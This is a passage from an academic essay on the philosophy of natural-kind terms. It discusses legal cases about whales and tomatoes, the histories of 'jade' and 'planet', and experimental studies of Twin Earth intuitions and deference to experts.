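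The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818* describes the trial, which took place on 30 and 31 December. Judd's expert was Samuel Mitchill, a former United States senator who taught natural history and chemistry at Columbia. He testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man" and that only politicians and lawyers still pretended otherwise. The Swedish naturalist Linnaeus had stopped classifying whales as fish sixty years earlier. Maurice's lawyers offered evidence that people commonly took "fish oil" to include whale oil, and cited scripture. The jury found for Maurice in fifteen minutes.

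Judd asked for a new trial. The presiding judge, Richard Riker, delayed his decision because the state legislature was about to consider a new fish-oil bill. The new law limited inspection to fish liver oil. Riker inferred that the old law must have covered whale oil, and he denied Judd's request. Maurice then resigned because the new law had made his office worth too little.

The jurors could have accepted everything Mitchill said about whales and still voted for Maurice, because they had to decide what "fish oil" covered in a law about barrels. Similarly, someone who knows that a peanut is a legume still expects to find peanuts in a bag of mixed nuts. The verdict therefore fits best with an ordinary sense of "fish oil" that did not depend on zoology. It is weak evidence of whether the jurors thought whales were fish, since they did not have to give reasons.

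The later history of the word "fish" seems to fit Putnam's view better. Ordinary speakers eventually adopted the experts' usage, and today an adult will correct a child who calls a whale a fish. Putnam can say that whales were never fish and that people slowly found this out.

Joseph LaPorte, the philosopher who argued that chemists refined the word "water" to include heavy water, offers another explanation in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004). He argues that "Whales are mammals, not fish" was vague as earlier speakers used it, and that scientists made it true by refining the meanings of its words rather than discovering that it was true. As Neil Levy explains in a review of the book, LaPorte thought that people could have decided either way about whales and fish, but could not rightly have decided that whales were rodents. LaPorte also thought that zoologists who met egg-laying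 mammals such as the platypus could just as correctly have classified them as non-mammals, because the earlier use of "mammal" had not settled whether the word applied to an animal that has hair and milk but lays eggs.

The whale is a better case for LaPorte than for the view that experts simply found out what "fish" had always covered. Lungs, warm blood and milk set a whale apart from a cod, and anyone who classifies by such features will agree with Mitchill. But many biologists now classify by descent, and the smallest complete branch of the family tree that contains every fish also contains whales and people. By that standard, Mitchill was right that a whale is no more a fish than a man is, but only because both are fish. Discovering a hidden nature does not settle how to use a word when there is more than one hidden nature to choose from.

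### Tomatoes at the port of New York

In the spring of 1886, the Nix family imported tomatoes from the West Indies. The tariff act of 1883 put a ten percent duty on vegetables but none on fruit. Edward Hedden, who collected duties at the port of New York, charged the ten percent. The importers paid under protest and sued him in February 1887 to get their money back.

At the trial, the importers' lawyer read out dictionary definitions of "fruit" and "vegetable" and called two witnesses who had sold both for thirty years. Neither knew of any special meaning the words had in the trade, although one thought that dealers used "fruit" only for plants or parts of plants that contain the seeds. Hedden's lawyer answered with the dictionary entries for peas, eggplants, cucumbers, squashes and peppers. These contain seeds too, so if seeds made tomatoes fruit, they would make all of these fruit as well.

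In 1889 Judge Lacombe of the federal Circuit Court directed the jury in *Nix et al. v. Hedden* to find for Hedden. He reasoned that a legislature chooses its words to suit the people the law is for. A tariff is for the community at large, and in common speech "vegetable" covers tomatoes and "fruit" does not, whatever a dictionary may say about botany.

The Supreme Court agreed on 10 May 1893. In the opinion, which FindLaw publishes, Justice Gray granted that tomatoes are botanically the fruit of a vine. But he said that sellers and buyers of food call them vegetables, because people grow them in kitchen gardens and eat them with the soup, fish or meat, not as dessert. He compared the case to an earlier attempt to class beans as seeds. Botanists count both beans and walnuts as seeds, but merchants and ordinary speakers do not.

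The best explanation of this case is clearly that "fruit" has two senses. Nobody in the courtroom disagreed about what a tomato is, and no discovery about tomatoes could have changed the result. Gray neither said that the botanists were wrong nor treated their definition as a correction of what cooks say. A person can say that a tomato is a fruit and that it does not belong in a fruit salad without seeming to contradict himself.

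Gray treated the ordinary meaning of a word as something judges must know without proof, not something they choose, and he used dictionaries only to refresh the court's memory. The weak point of the opinion is that the justices relied on their own sense of how people talk. One definition in evidence described fruit as the part of a plant that contains the seed, especially if it is juicy and pulpy, which fits a tomato very well. The justices were probably right about ordinary usage, but a survey of shoppers would have been better evidence.

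If the witnesses had reported a special meaning in the trade, the courts would have followed it, so merchants, but not botanists, could have overruled ordinary usage. Putnam's division of linguistic labor does not determine which specialists have the last word when a community has several kinds. The judges chose merchants because the tariff regulated what merchants do.

### One word for two kinds of jade

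Putnam used "jade" as an example of a word that covers two minerals with different hidden structures. Jadeite is a compound of sodium and aluminum, while nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron. Putnam wrote that the two minerals have the same texture and that the Chinese "do not recognize a difference" between them. Likewise, if H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, "water" would have covered both, and travelers to Twin Earth would have reported that the liquid there was the XYZ kind of water.

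On Putnam's account, what a word applies to depends heavily on when its speakers encountered each substance. A word used for two substances from the beginning applies to both, but if people have used it for only one and come across the other later, it does not apply to the other, however similar the two look.

LaPorte argued that Putnam had the history wrong. On his account, Chinese speakers had used their word for jade only for nephrite for thousands of years. When jadeite reached them, their carvers knew nephrite so well that they recognized at once that the new stone was different. They were like a traveler who lands on Twin Earth already knowing that XYZ is not H₂O, and if Putnam was right, they should have refused to call the stone jade. After a period of debate and uncertainty, they extended the word to it. LaPorte concluded that the word had been vague about whether it applied to such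 a stone, and that refusing to extend it would have been equally correct.

He used topaz and ruby to show that people can choose whether stones with the same structure share a name, just as they have given one name to different structures. "Topaz" was at first a word for a yellow stone, and when people found blue stones with basically the same structure, they called those topaz too. But they kept "ruby" for red stones, although stones of other colors share its structure.

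Hacking has also written about the history of the word "jade", which he calls almost bizarre. He thinks it illustrates Kripke's remark that a word can shift from one real reference to another. This description damages Putnam's argument less than LaPorte's does. If the Chinese word referred only to nephrite until speakers changed its reference, then jadeite was not jade when it first arrived, just as XYZ is not water, and Putnam would have been wrong only about what people do next. LaPorte's description implies that before speakers made their choice there was no fact about whether jadeite was jade, and so perhaps none about whether XYZ was water in 1750.

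Levy doubts that the example proves so much. LaPorte reports that the Chinese distinguish the two stones, at least sometimes. If they do, Levy suggests, calling both "jade" may be no more significant than calling koalas "bears".

More recent work on the Chinese words strengthens this doubt. In *Broken Bangle* (2025), Liu, Hughes and colleagues report that Chinese has no word equivalent to "jade". The word *yù* covers nephrite and jadeite, but also agate, jasper, turquoise, lapis lazuli and many other carving stones, so long as they are beautiful and tough and take a polish. The stone that Westerners call jadeite also has its own name, *fěi cuì*. It came from Myanmar, and regular trade began only in the eighteenth century, after the Qianlong emperor's armies had failed to seize the mines. Liu, Hughes and colleagues are gemologists who want the world's gem trade to replace "jadeite" with *fěi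 cuì*. They had support from jade businesses and relied on machine translation for their Chinese texts. But it is easy to check that the stone has a separate everyday name, and that is enough to show that Putnam's remark about the Chinese was mistaken.

LaPorte's argument also has a problem if *yù* was already a broad word for fine carving stones by the time jadeite arrived, because applying it to jadeite would have been no more a decision than calling a new metal "shiny". The case resembles Twin Earth only if *yù* had previously been reserved for nephrite. Chinese writings from before the trade with Myanmar could settle this if they show whether carvers readily called agate *yù* or insisted that it was not real *yù*.

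The European word has a different history, and Putnam's account fits it better. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour found that some of the stones Europeans were calling "jade" differed in composition from nephrite, and he named the new mineral jadeite. Both minerals were among the samples called jade before anyone in Europe could tell them apart, which is the situation Putnam imagined for water. People went on calling both of them jade. John Dupré, in a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, contrasts this with the case of whales. Experts persuaded the public to stop calling whales fish, but they left the public's use of "jade" alone when they found that it covered two kinds. The chemistry did not require them to leave it alone. Mineralogists could have announced that only nephrite was true jade, and the public might have believed them.

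Putnam's conditional claim about two kinds of water therefore still holds, and the European word is an example of it. The Chinese case is at most a disputed counterexample to his stronger claim, that a community which knows only one substance must exclude a look-alike it meets later.

### The vote on Pluto, 2006

Experts disagreed with one another about what counts as a planet. In 2005 astronomers announced that they had discovered Eris, a distant body orbiting the Sun that seemed to be larger than Pluto. If Pluto was a planet, it was hard to see why Eris was not, and there were probably many more bodies like it. The International Astronomical Union, which is responsible for naming astronomical objects, took up the question at its August 2006 meeting in Prague.

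An early draft would have raised the number of planets from nine to twelve by adding Eris, the asteroid Ceres and Pluto's companion Charon. Members objected, and on 24 August the meeting adopted a narrower definition. Under it, a planet in our solar system must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighborhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition because it shares its region with many other icy bodies. The resolution that made it a "dwarf planet" passed by 237 votes to 157.

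Many people did not accept Pluto's reclassification, and some planetary scientists still call it a planet. In 2007 the New Mexico House of Representatives declared Pluto a planet whenever it passes through the state's night skies. Pluto's discoverer had lived in New Mexico for decades.

It would be odd to say that astronomers discovered what "planet" had meant all along when they voted to reclassify Pluto. Planets have no common hidden structure, since Jupiter is mostly gas and Mars is rock. In such cases, Putnam lets superficial features decide what a word applies to, but Pluto shares many of those with the planets. The people who promoted the vote also did not intend to separate a technical sense of the word from the ordinary one. They expected schoolbooks to change, as later happened.

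LaPorte's explanation fits Eris well, because nobody had ever had to say whether "planet" covered a body like that until astronomers had to choose. It fits Pluto less well, because children had learned since the 1930s that Pluto was the ninth planet, which made it a standard example of the word rather than a borderline case. Removing it looks more like changing the word's meaning than refining a vague one. Astronomers had made a similar change in the nineteenth century, when they stopped counting Ceres as a planet half a century after its discovery.

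In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call disputes of this sort *metalinguistic negotiations*, in which each speaker uses a word in a certain way to advocate using it that way. One of their examples is an argument over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Both sides know the same facts about Secretariat's speed and strength. Perhaps one uses "athlete" only for humans and the other does not, so that each says something true in his own sense. They still disagree, because calling someone an athlete offers a kind of respect, and they differ over who should get it.

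The theory explains why the dispute over Pluto continued after everyone had learned the facts. Astronomers who favored the new definition pointed out that the old list of planets would soon grow without limit. Critics replied that whether something counts as a planet should depend on its own features, not on what else is near its orbit. These are reasons for drawing the line in a particular place, and they would be irrelevant to a dispute about where the line already was. The negotiation was open in the meeting hall, where members were voting on a definition, but it was usually hidden elsewhere, because people who insisted that Pluto was a planet seemed to be talking about Pluto and not about the word "planet".

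Many of those people would deny that they were arguing about how to use a word. Plunkett and Sundell can reply, plausibly, that speakers often do not know what kind of dispute they are in. But if what speakers say about their own dispute does not count against the theory, it cannot count strongly for it either, so the theory has to be judged on other evidence.

### Telling the explanations apart

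The explanations predict different behavior from people who have learned all the relevant facts:

| Explanation | What informed speakers should do |
|---|---|
| One meaning, which experts can apply correctly | Take back what they said and call it a mistake |
| An ordinary sense and a technical sense | Accept both statements, each in its own setting, and take back neither |
| No settled application until the community chooses | Hesitate, disagree among themselves, and accept that they could have gone the other way |
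| A dispute about how to use the word | Keep arguing, and give reasons about what the word is for |

By this test, the tomato case is the easiest, and Pluto's defenders and opponents behaved as Plunkett and Sundell would expect. Whales and jade are harder. People today say that earlier generations were wrong to think whales were fish, but this doesn't favor Putnam over LaPorte, because both expect people to say it. Once a community has refined the word "fish" to exclude whales, anyone who uses the refined word will judge the old statements by it and find them false. A retraction is good evidence only if it comes from people who have learned the facts but have not yet adopted the experts' way of talking. Such evidence could have come from New Yorkers who heard Mitchill's testimony about whales for the first time, and from the Chinese carvers who were still debating what to call the new stone.

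Dupré also doubts LaPorte's claim that communities tend to resolve the vagueness in their words over time, and he doubts that such a tendency would be good. He sees no benefit in persuading people that birds are dinosaurs, since most people's reasons for telling animals apart have little to do with evolutionary history. If he is right, a word can remain vague for centuries without anyone minding, and historians will find no moment when its speakers chose a meaning. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing a substance or an animal, telling people what scientists have found inside it, and asking them what to call it before any custom has formed.

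## Experiments on how people apply kind words and defer to experts

When Putnam wrote that travelers would say the liquid on Twin Earth was not water, he relied on his own sense of how people use the word, and most philosophers shared his judgment. Since the 1990s, psychologists and experimental philosophers have told people similar stories and asked them what they would say.

Most of these studies compare two theories. According to a *description theory*, a kind word applies to whatever fits the descriptions that speakers associate with it, usually of how a thing looks, tastes or behaves. According to a *causal-historical theory*, inspired by Kripke and Putnam, the word applies to whatever has the same nature as the samples people introduced it to name, and later speakers borrow the word from earlier ones. The description theory predicts that people will call XYZ water, while the causal-historical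 theory predicts that they will refuse.

### Tea, salt water and robot cats

The psychologist Barbara Malt (1994) compared how much H₂O people think various liquids on Earth contain with whether they call those liquids water. As Tobia, Newman and Knobe report in *Water is and is not H2O*, her participants estimated that tea is 91 percent H₂O and salt water 83 percent, though salt water presumably counts as water and tea does not. Malt concluded that people must consider something besides composition.

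Her figures refute the idea that people call a liquid "water" whenever they think it contains enough H₂O. They are weaker evidence against Putnam, who thought that what counts as the same liquid depends on our interests. Someone who asks what is in a cup usually wants to know whether it is tea or coffee, and a person can answer "tea" without denying that tea is mostly water.

*Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* extended this work to chemists. The responses of Malt's lay participants contradict the view that people who learn about H₂O treat it as the essence of water, but the chemists' responses partly support it. Laypeople also know that water is H₂O, so the groups probably differ because this fact matters less to laypeople. Putnam's theory allows for this, since a chemist and a cook can share a word while knowing and caring about different things.

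Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996) tested "cat" and other common kind words with stories based on Putnam's. Participants judged whether statements about the discoveries in the stories were true. Devitt and Porter (2021) report in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* that only 58 percent of the answers in one experiment and 76 percent in another fitted the causal-historical theory. Many participants also seemed to contradict themselves by giving the same verdict on two statements: that Tibby is a cat, though we were wrong to think she was a mammal, and that Tibby is not a cat but a robot controlled from Mars. Braisby and colleagues inferred that people switch between two interpretations of "cat".

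Another explanation is that the stories simply confused people. Devitt and Porter cite evidence that participants tend to accept sentences they do not understand, and a story about a pet controlled from Mars is easy to misunderstand.

### One Twin Earth story and its wording

Tobia and colleagues gave people a story about water that another researcher, Corcoran, had written for a different purpose, so they could not bias it toward their own hypothesis. In the story, astronauts land on a planet that looks exactly like Earth, take off their helmets and quench their thirst from the lakes. They analyze the liquid and find that it is made of single elements and contains no compounds, so it is not H₂O. Scientists then report that it does not belong to the same scientific category as the liquid in Earth's lakes, but that "this difference is immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification."

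Tobia and colleagues recruited 600 people online and analyzed the answers of the 391 who passed two simple checks that they had understood the story. Some participants read about a liquid that resembles water and chose one of three answers: that it is water, that it is not water, or that it is water in one sense but "ultimately", in another sense, "not truly water at all". Others read similar stories about a metal that resembles gold or an animal that resembles a tiger. Another group read versions in which the new thing differed from the familiar kind in appearance as well as structure.

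| Story | Water (gold, a tiger) in one sense but not in another | Simply is | Simply is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, same appearance | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold, same appearance | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger, same appearance | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water, different appearance | 15% | 4% | 81% |
| Gold, different appearance | 19% | 11% | 69% |
| Tiger, different appearance | 25% | 0% | 75% |

Only a quarter of participants agreed with Putnam that the liquid that looks like water is simply not water. Tobia and colleagues concluded that people have two standards for belonging to a natural kind, one based on hidden structure and the other on surface features. When the standards conflict, people say the thing belongs in one sense but not in another.

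The wording helps produce this result. The scientists' remark that the difference is immaterial outside science comes close to giving the reader the two-sense answer, since it treats the liquid as different for chemists and the same for everyone else. With this remark the scientists also disclaim any authority over everyday speech, whereas Putnam supposed that their discoveries bear on it. The remark appears only in the stories where the new thing looks like the old one, so the table cannot separate the effect of the remark from the effect of appearance.

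The two-sense answer is also hard to classify, and the main figure to report depends on which side it is counted with. It combines a limited claim, that there is "a sense" in which the liquid is water, with Putnam's verdict that it is not, strengthened by "ultimately" and "truly". If we add the people who chose it to those who said the liquid is not water, 79 percent accepted that the liquid is ultimately not truly water. If we add them instead to those who said it is water, 75 percent accepted that there is a sense in which it is.

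Tobia and colleagues considered whether their participants meant only that people could loosely call the liquid "water". They found this less plausible because of an earlier study about a mother who has no feeling for her children and looks after them to be seen as caring. People say that she is clearly a mother in one sense but not in a deeper sense, and they mean both literally. That example shows that such a sentence can express two literal senses, but not that it does so in this experiment. The cold mother is undoubtedly a mother in the literal sense, whereas the experiment was supposed to find out whether the liquid is literally water.

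Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja (2009) used a different wording and got a very different result. When they let people answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", only 17 percent did. They tested an invented word, "zircaum", so part of the difference in results may come from the word being unfamiliar. But if everyone had two meanings for every kind word, we should expect more than 17 percent to choose that answer.

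In a second version of their experiment, Tobia and colleagues asked 182 people to rate the two halves of the mixed answer separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). When the new thing looked like the old one, the average rating was 4.73 for the claim that it belongs to the kind in a sense and 4.39 for the claim that in a sense it truly does not. Both averages are slightly above the midpoint of 4, and the researchers called the agreement moderate.

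They then placed the story in different settings for 456 new participants. In the legal version, a town forbids residents to create a pool of water in their yards without approval, and an astronaut fills a pool with the liquid from Twin Earth. In the scientific version, a university requires chemistry instructors to give students a sample of water, and the astronaut hands out the same liquid. A neutral version mentioned only that there was a controversy. People agreed most that the liquid was water in the legal version and least in the scientific one. The effect was small, with the setting accounting for about 4 percent of the variation in ratings.

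A rule about pools presumably exists to prevent accidents and floods, and a pool of XYZ is just as dangerous as a pool of water. Some participants may have first decided whether the rule should cover the astronaut's pool, as the judges in the tomato case had to decide what a tariff covered, and then given the answer about water that fitted their decision.

Because these stories are so strange, the researchers also tested a more ordinary one about laboratory fish that look and taste exactly like salmon but have modified genes. Again, people were more willing to call the fish salmon in the legal setting, a tax on salmon at a farmers' market, than in the scientific one. The pattern was the same among 150 online participants and 193 graduate students, nearly all from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Devitt and Porter, who distrust most of the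 stories, consider this the best evidence that people's use of kind words varies with the setting. It is good evidence, but the salmon story also includes the remark that the difference is immaterial outside science.

A word can also apply in one setting and not in another without having two meanings. Orange juice may count as healthy when we are thinking about vitamins and unhealthy when we are thinking about sugar, but "healthy" has the same meaning in both cases. Tobia and colleagues raised this possibility against their own view and proposed a test. If people also say that a man of five feet eleven is tall in one sense and not in another, then they may just be using "in one sense" to describe a borderline case.

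### The right structure with the wrong appearance

Putnam's account of samples makes two claims. Something that looks like water but has a different structure is not water, and anything with water's structure is water, however it looks. Nearly every earlier experiment tested only the first claim. *Reports from Twin Earth* (Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä, 2019) tested both in three experiments with five familiar words, including "water" and "tiger".

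Their ordinary Twin Earth stories decisively confirmed Putnam's prediction, unlike the results of Tobia and colleagues, but their *reverse* Twin Earth stories did not. In one of these, explorers find a planet where H₂O is mysteriously a greenish solid at any temperature up to about 800 °C. Participants saw a picture of the lumps, and the researchers concluded from their answers that a thing must have the familiar appearance to some extent, as well as the hidden structure, to belong to the kind. People's judgments also came in degrees, and they applied the word more readily the more a new sample resembled the familiar ones.

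Devitt and Porter reply that the green lumps do not have the nature of water. A substance's nature is supposed to cause its appearance and behavior, so if the stuff on the strange planet stays solid at 800 °C, its nature must differ from water's, even if its formula is H₂O. They suggest repeating the experiment with animals, since it is easy to explain how a different environment could make a real tiger grow up looking unlike ours.

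Putnam could reply more simply that he defined the same-liquid relation to hold only between liquids, and a greenish solid is not a liquid. A participant who refuses to call the lumps water may be using the word as he defined it. This reply does not work for "tiger" or any other word without such a restriction, so the experiment with animals would be a better test. The finding that judgments come in degrees is harder for him to accommodate, because his formulas divide everything into water and not water. He did admit at the outset, however, that extensions are an idealization.

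### An animal nobody ever saw

In *Ambiguous Reference* (2016), Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argued that a kind word sometimes works as the causal-historical theory claims and sometimes as the description theory claims, depending on the conversation. One of their stories was about the catoblepas, a beast in medieval writings. Some participants appeared to contradict themselves, which the authors explained as switching between two meanings.

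Devitt and Porter hoped to defend the causal-historical theory. They suspected that earlier studies had erred by asking people for opinions about reference or giving them ready-made sentences, so they rewrote the catoblepas story and asked people to produce their own sentences. In their version, early biologists describe a bull-like animal with a scaly back, poisonous breath and a head so heavy it always hangs down. No such animal ever lived, and historians later discover that the biologists had seen wildebeests and misdescribed them. Catoblepas exist and are wildebeests if the word applies to whatever the biologists were looking at, but there are none if it applies to whatever fits the description.

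Devitt and Porter asked 80 people to write what, if anything, textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas. Thirty wrote as if the animals were real, 23 wrote as if they were not, and Devitt and Porter could not classify the other 27. One of those 27 wrote that the animals were really wildebeests, "so there is no such thing as Catoblepas."

The researchers then asked people to judge sentences about catoblepas. Of 38 people who read that catoblepas were real animals that people in the Middle Ages had falsely described, 34 judged the sentence true. Of 40 others who read that catoblepas did not really exist, 33 judged that sentence true. When 62 new participants judged both sentences, one after the other, half gave seemingly contradictory answers, nearly always by accepting both. Another 40 saw the two sentences together and could choose either or both. Twenty-two chose only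 the first, 16 chose only the second, and two chose both. Participants who rated their confidence were very confident whichever way they answered.

Earlier results with proper names were much clearer. Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, found usage that counted decisively against description theories. Even when they offered people a sentence that such a theory would make true, 95 percent of the answers about one name and 81 percent about another went against the theory, compared with 17.5 percent for "catoblepas".

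The apparent contradictions may have more to do with the sentences than with the word. The biologists saw real animals but described one that did not exist, so a reader can accept both sentences without confusion by taking one to be about the animals they saw and the other about the animal they described. Several participants explained their answers in almost exactly this way. One wrote that the creature "as described did not exist" but was an actual animal that people had described inaccurately. English speakers talk the same way about sea monsters that turn out to have been whales.

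Devitt and Porter concluded more drastically that people in their own experiment, who had just met the word "catoblepas", had no settled use of it, so their answers showed only what they guessed the experimenter meant. They made the same criticism of the study of "zircaum" and of one by Genone and Lombrozo (2012). Genone and Lombrozo had tested the invented word "tyleritis" and found that most people used both descriptions and causal history to judge what it referred to. They took this to support a *hybrid theory*, on which a kind word has a single meaning and both factors help determine what it applies to. Devitt and Porter still thought the guesses were indirect evidence, because people presumably guess that a new word works like words they already know.

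They propose that different words work in different ways. Biologists use "echidna" for a group of animals with a certain ancestry or genetic make-up, whatever the animals look like. "Predator" applies to whatever preys on other animals. "Water" and "salmon" may be hybrid, because we have practical reasons to care about how these things look and taste and are also interested in what explains it. They prefer the hybrid theory to the claim that such words are ambiguous. An ambiguous word should have two regular uses, as "bank" does, and nothing in ordinary speech suggests that people regularly use "salmon" in two senses.

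In 2023 Devitt and Porter tested this view on two real terms. The philosopher Genoveva Martí reports in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms* that their results supported a causal-historical theory of "Rio de Janeiro myrtle", the name of a plant with no practical importance for most people, but not of "rice". In one story, a laboratory creates a seed that looks and tastes like rice and is just as nutritious, but has a completely different genetic structure, and a chef serves it as rice. Most answers agreed with the causal-historical theory, but a substantial minority did not. Unlike Tobia and colleagues, Devitt and Porter found no important difference between answers when the seeds turned up in a restaurant and when they turned up in a botany class.

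### Do people follow the experts?

These experiments were not designed to test the division of linguistic labor, but some of them bear on it. In the story about water, scientists tell the reader that the liquid belongs to a different scientific category, yet three quarters of readers still allowed that it was water in at least one sense. The scientists also say that their category does not matter outside science, which weakens this result as evidence against deference.

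The psychologist Nick Braisby tested deference more directly in *Deference in Categorization* (2001). He reasoned that people who believe in hidden essences should reclassify a thing when they learn about its internal structure, and should defer to the relevant experts. In his first study, even large changes to a living thing's genes did not radically change what people called it. In two further studies, people deferred to experts only conditionally, and they also systematically deferred to non-experts. Braisby concluded that belief in essences only partly explains how people classify things.

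The deference to non-experts is awkward for the view that ordinary speakers regard scientists as the authorities on words like "apple". Perhaps people were going along with what others say, whoever the others are. Putnam can accept this more easily than philosophers who build deference to experts into the ordinary speaker's concept, because on his account a speaker who follows his neighbors may be indirectly following the botanists.

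In *Early Understanding of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2002), Donna Lutz and Frank Keil asked children aged three to five what familiar experts, such as a doctor and a car mechanic, would know. Even the three-year-olds could match each expert with the more obvious kinds of knowledge, and the four- and five-year-olds could also work out who would understand the underlying principles. A child who knows that a doctor understands bodies has one of the skills that Putnam's "structured cooperation" requires. But the study tested only whether children know whom to ask about a thing, not whether they let that person settle what a word applies to.

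Devitt and Porter concluded from the catoblepas results that ordinary speakers borrow the reference of kind words from scientists less than the causal-historical theory predicts. The evidence is thin, because "catoblepas" was not a scientific word that the participants already shared with anyone. Devitt and Porter recognized this problem and called for experiments on whether people borrow the reference of words like "aluminum" and "elm", which are Putnam's own examples and the ones for which reliance on others is most plausible. An experimenter could ask people who cannot tell elms from beeches whether they were mistaken when they called a beech an elm.

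Koch and Wiegmann (2022), in *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, tested whether a word can come to refer to something new even though its speakers intend to keep its old reference, as Evans thought had happened to "Madagascar". They ran two experiments, one about "water" and one about "salt", each with 200 native English speakers. Both used variations on Twin Earth in which people keep applying the word to a different substance without realizing it. The answers indicated that the word's reference does change after long misapplication. Koch and Wiegmann took this as evidence against Kripke's view and as provisional support for Evans and Devitt's view that a word refers to the main causal source of the information that speakers now associate with it.

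In a trial run, some people judged a statement true because the speaker believed it, and others judged it by the language of Earth in 2020 rather than that of the eighteenth-century speaker in the story. So the experimenters first trained their participants with simple examples. In one, a shopper tells a friend that the tomatoes are on special offer, not realizing that the offer has just ended, and participants decide whether what she says is literally true. After this training, Putnam's verdicts were more common than earlier studies had suggested. Some of the earlier disagreement may have come from people answering different questions.

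### What the answers can show about reference

Koch and Wiegmann explain that lay judgments matter because Kripke, Evans and Devitt all defended their theories by describing cases and relying on judgments they expected ordinary people to share. If ordinary people do not share them, the theories lose some of their support. A well-known study by Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich (2004) applied this reasoning to proper names. Many people agreed with Kripke about his Gödel story, but many did not, and the proportions varied between cultures. Far less evidence of this kind exists for natural-kind words. Devitt and Porter tested only native English speakers, as did Koch and Wiegmann, who limited their conclusion accordingly.

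In *Whither Experimental Semantics?* (2012), Devitt proposed testing theories of reference mainly against how people use words, and only occasionally against their opinions about what words refer to. A person can speak English perfectly without being reliable about what makes a word refer to one thing rather than another, just as she can ride a bicycle without knowing any mechanics. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change people's opinions about reference. Asking people whether a sentence is true is better, because a person who agrees that "Catoblepas did not exist" is true is in effect using the sentence. But the experimenter still chooses the words, and the catoblepas experiment showed how much that matters. So the best evidence is what people write when they choose their own words.

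People sometimes use words incorrectly, which is a problem for this proposal. Archimedes would have called the counterfeit metal *chrysos*, and a record of everything he said would not reveal whether he was wrong. Devitt and Porter's method avoids this problem only by giving participants all the relevant facts before they speak. It therefore records how people who know those facts use a word, which is much closer to Putnam's question than ordinary usage is.

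Martí doubts that either kind of test shows what people really think. Every year she asks her students whether pigs would fly if we called birds "pigs", and about 80 percent raise their hands. She does not conclude from this that they believe renaming an animal could make it fly. After a short discussion, they see that they had answered a different question. She thinks the answers in the experiments are also first reactions, which should prompt reflection rather than decide whether a theory is correct.

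To encourage reflection, Martí describes cases in which a mistake could be dangerous. She asks whether you would order a dish made from the new seeds for a friend who is severely allergic to most foods but can safely eat rice, and whether, if you were badly dehydrated, you would accept untested XYZ directly into your veins. Martí would refuse both. Substances with different structures may behave differently in the next case even if they have behaved alike in every case so far.

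Her caution is sensible, but it does not settle how the words apply. Chemists count heavy water as water, yet nobody should accept a drip of it. A person could likewise count XYZ as an unfamiliar kind of water and still refuse a drip of it. Martí also argues that Putnam's fundamental point was about substances, since XYZ and H₂O are different kinds of thing whatever we call them. But the Twin Earth argument needs a premise about language, that Oscar's word is true of H₂O and not of XYZ.

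Martí makes a stronger reply about the burden of proof. Description theorists held that a word can never refer without a description in the speaker's mind that determines its reference, so their critics only had to find some words that do. Other words may still work by description. Putnam had already allowed for variation with context, so the varied answers should not have surprised him. It is a mistake to assume that externalism must be true of every use of every word. Martí also points out that a description need not concern appearances, since "tungsten" may simply mean the element with atomic number 74.

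If she is right, Putnam keeps most of what he needs even on the two-sense interpretation of the data, where "water" has one sense that follows appearance and another that follows hidden structure. In the second sense, Oscar's word and Twin Oscar's word are true of different liquids, and one such pair is enough for the contradiction that Putnam derived. But the surveys cannot establish that speakers in 1750 already used the word in the second sense, because the people who answered them had grown up knowing that water is H₂O. Zemach and Mellor could accept every result from the experiments and still say that people acquired this sense when they learned chemistry.

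## From the meaning of words to the content of thoughts

In the 1970s, Putnam held that Oscar and Twin Oscar differ in what their words mean but not in what they think. On this view, when the two men say "Water is wet", they say different things but think the same thing. McGinn and Burge argued that Putnam's reasons for saying that the men's words differ in meaning are also reasons for saying that their thoughts differ.

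### How we report beliefs

To tell someone what Oscar believes, we put a sentence after the word "that": Oscar believes that water is wet. The sentence gives the *content* of his belief. We cannot report Twin Oscar's belief with the same sentence, because our word "water" is not true of the liquid he talks about. Philosophers have therefore coined the word "twater" for XYZ and say that Twin Oscar believes that twater is wet. The argument from words to thoughts runs as follows:

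1. "Water is wet" has one meaning when Oscar says it and another when Twin Oscar does.
2. What a sincere speaker says is what he believes.
3. So what Oscar believes differs from what Twin Oscar believes.
4. Beliefs with different contents are different beliefs.
5. So two people can be exactly alike inside and have different beliefs.

Line 1 is Putnam's. Line 2 is the extra premise, which Macdonald (1998), in *Externalism and Norms*, attributes to Burge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stronger version of this premise, on which the content of a belief is the meaning of the sentence that reports it. Putnam has a reason to reject the stronger version, because Oscar does not know that "beech" and "Buche" are synonyms. But the argument only requires that sentences with different meanings express different beliefs, and synonyms are not counterexamples to that.

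Someone who agrees with David Lewis that "water" has a single meaning on both planets can reject line 1 of the argument. Others accept line 1 and reject line 2. They can hold that a belief report describes a state in Oscar's head and also relates that state to the liquid around him. The state is the same for both men, and only the liquid differs. In 1980 Jerry Fodor took a position of this kind, writing that people on Twin Earth have the thought that water is wet, although their thought is about XYZ. The drawback is that a sincere and competent speaker no longer says exactly what he thinks. Oscar's sentence means that water is wet, but he shares the thought behind it with Twin Oscar, and neither man has a sentence that means just what that thought does. Philosophers who believe in such shared thoughts say that they have *narrow content*, but it is hard to say what that content is.

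### Which liquid, or which thought?

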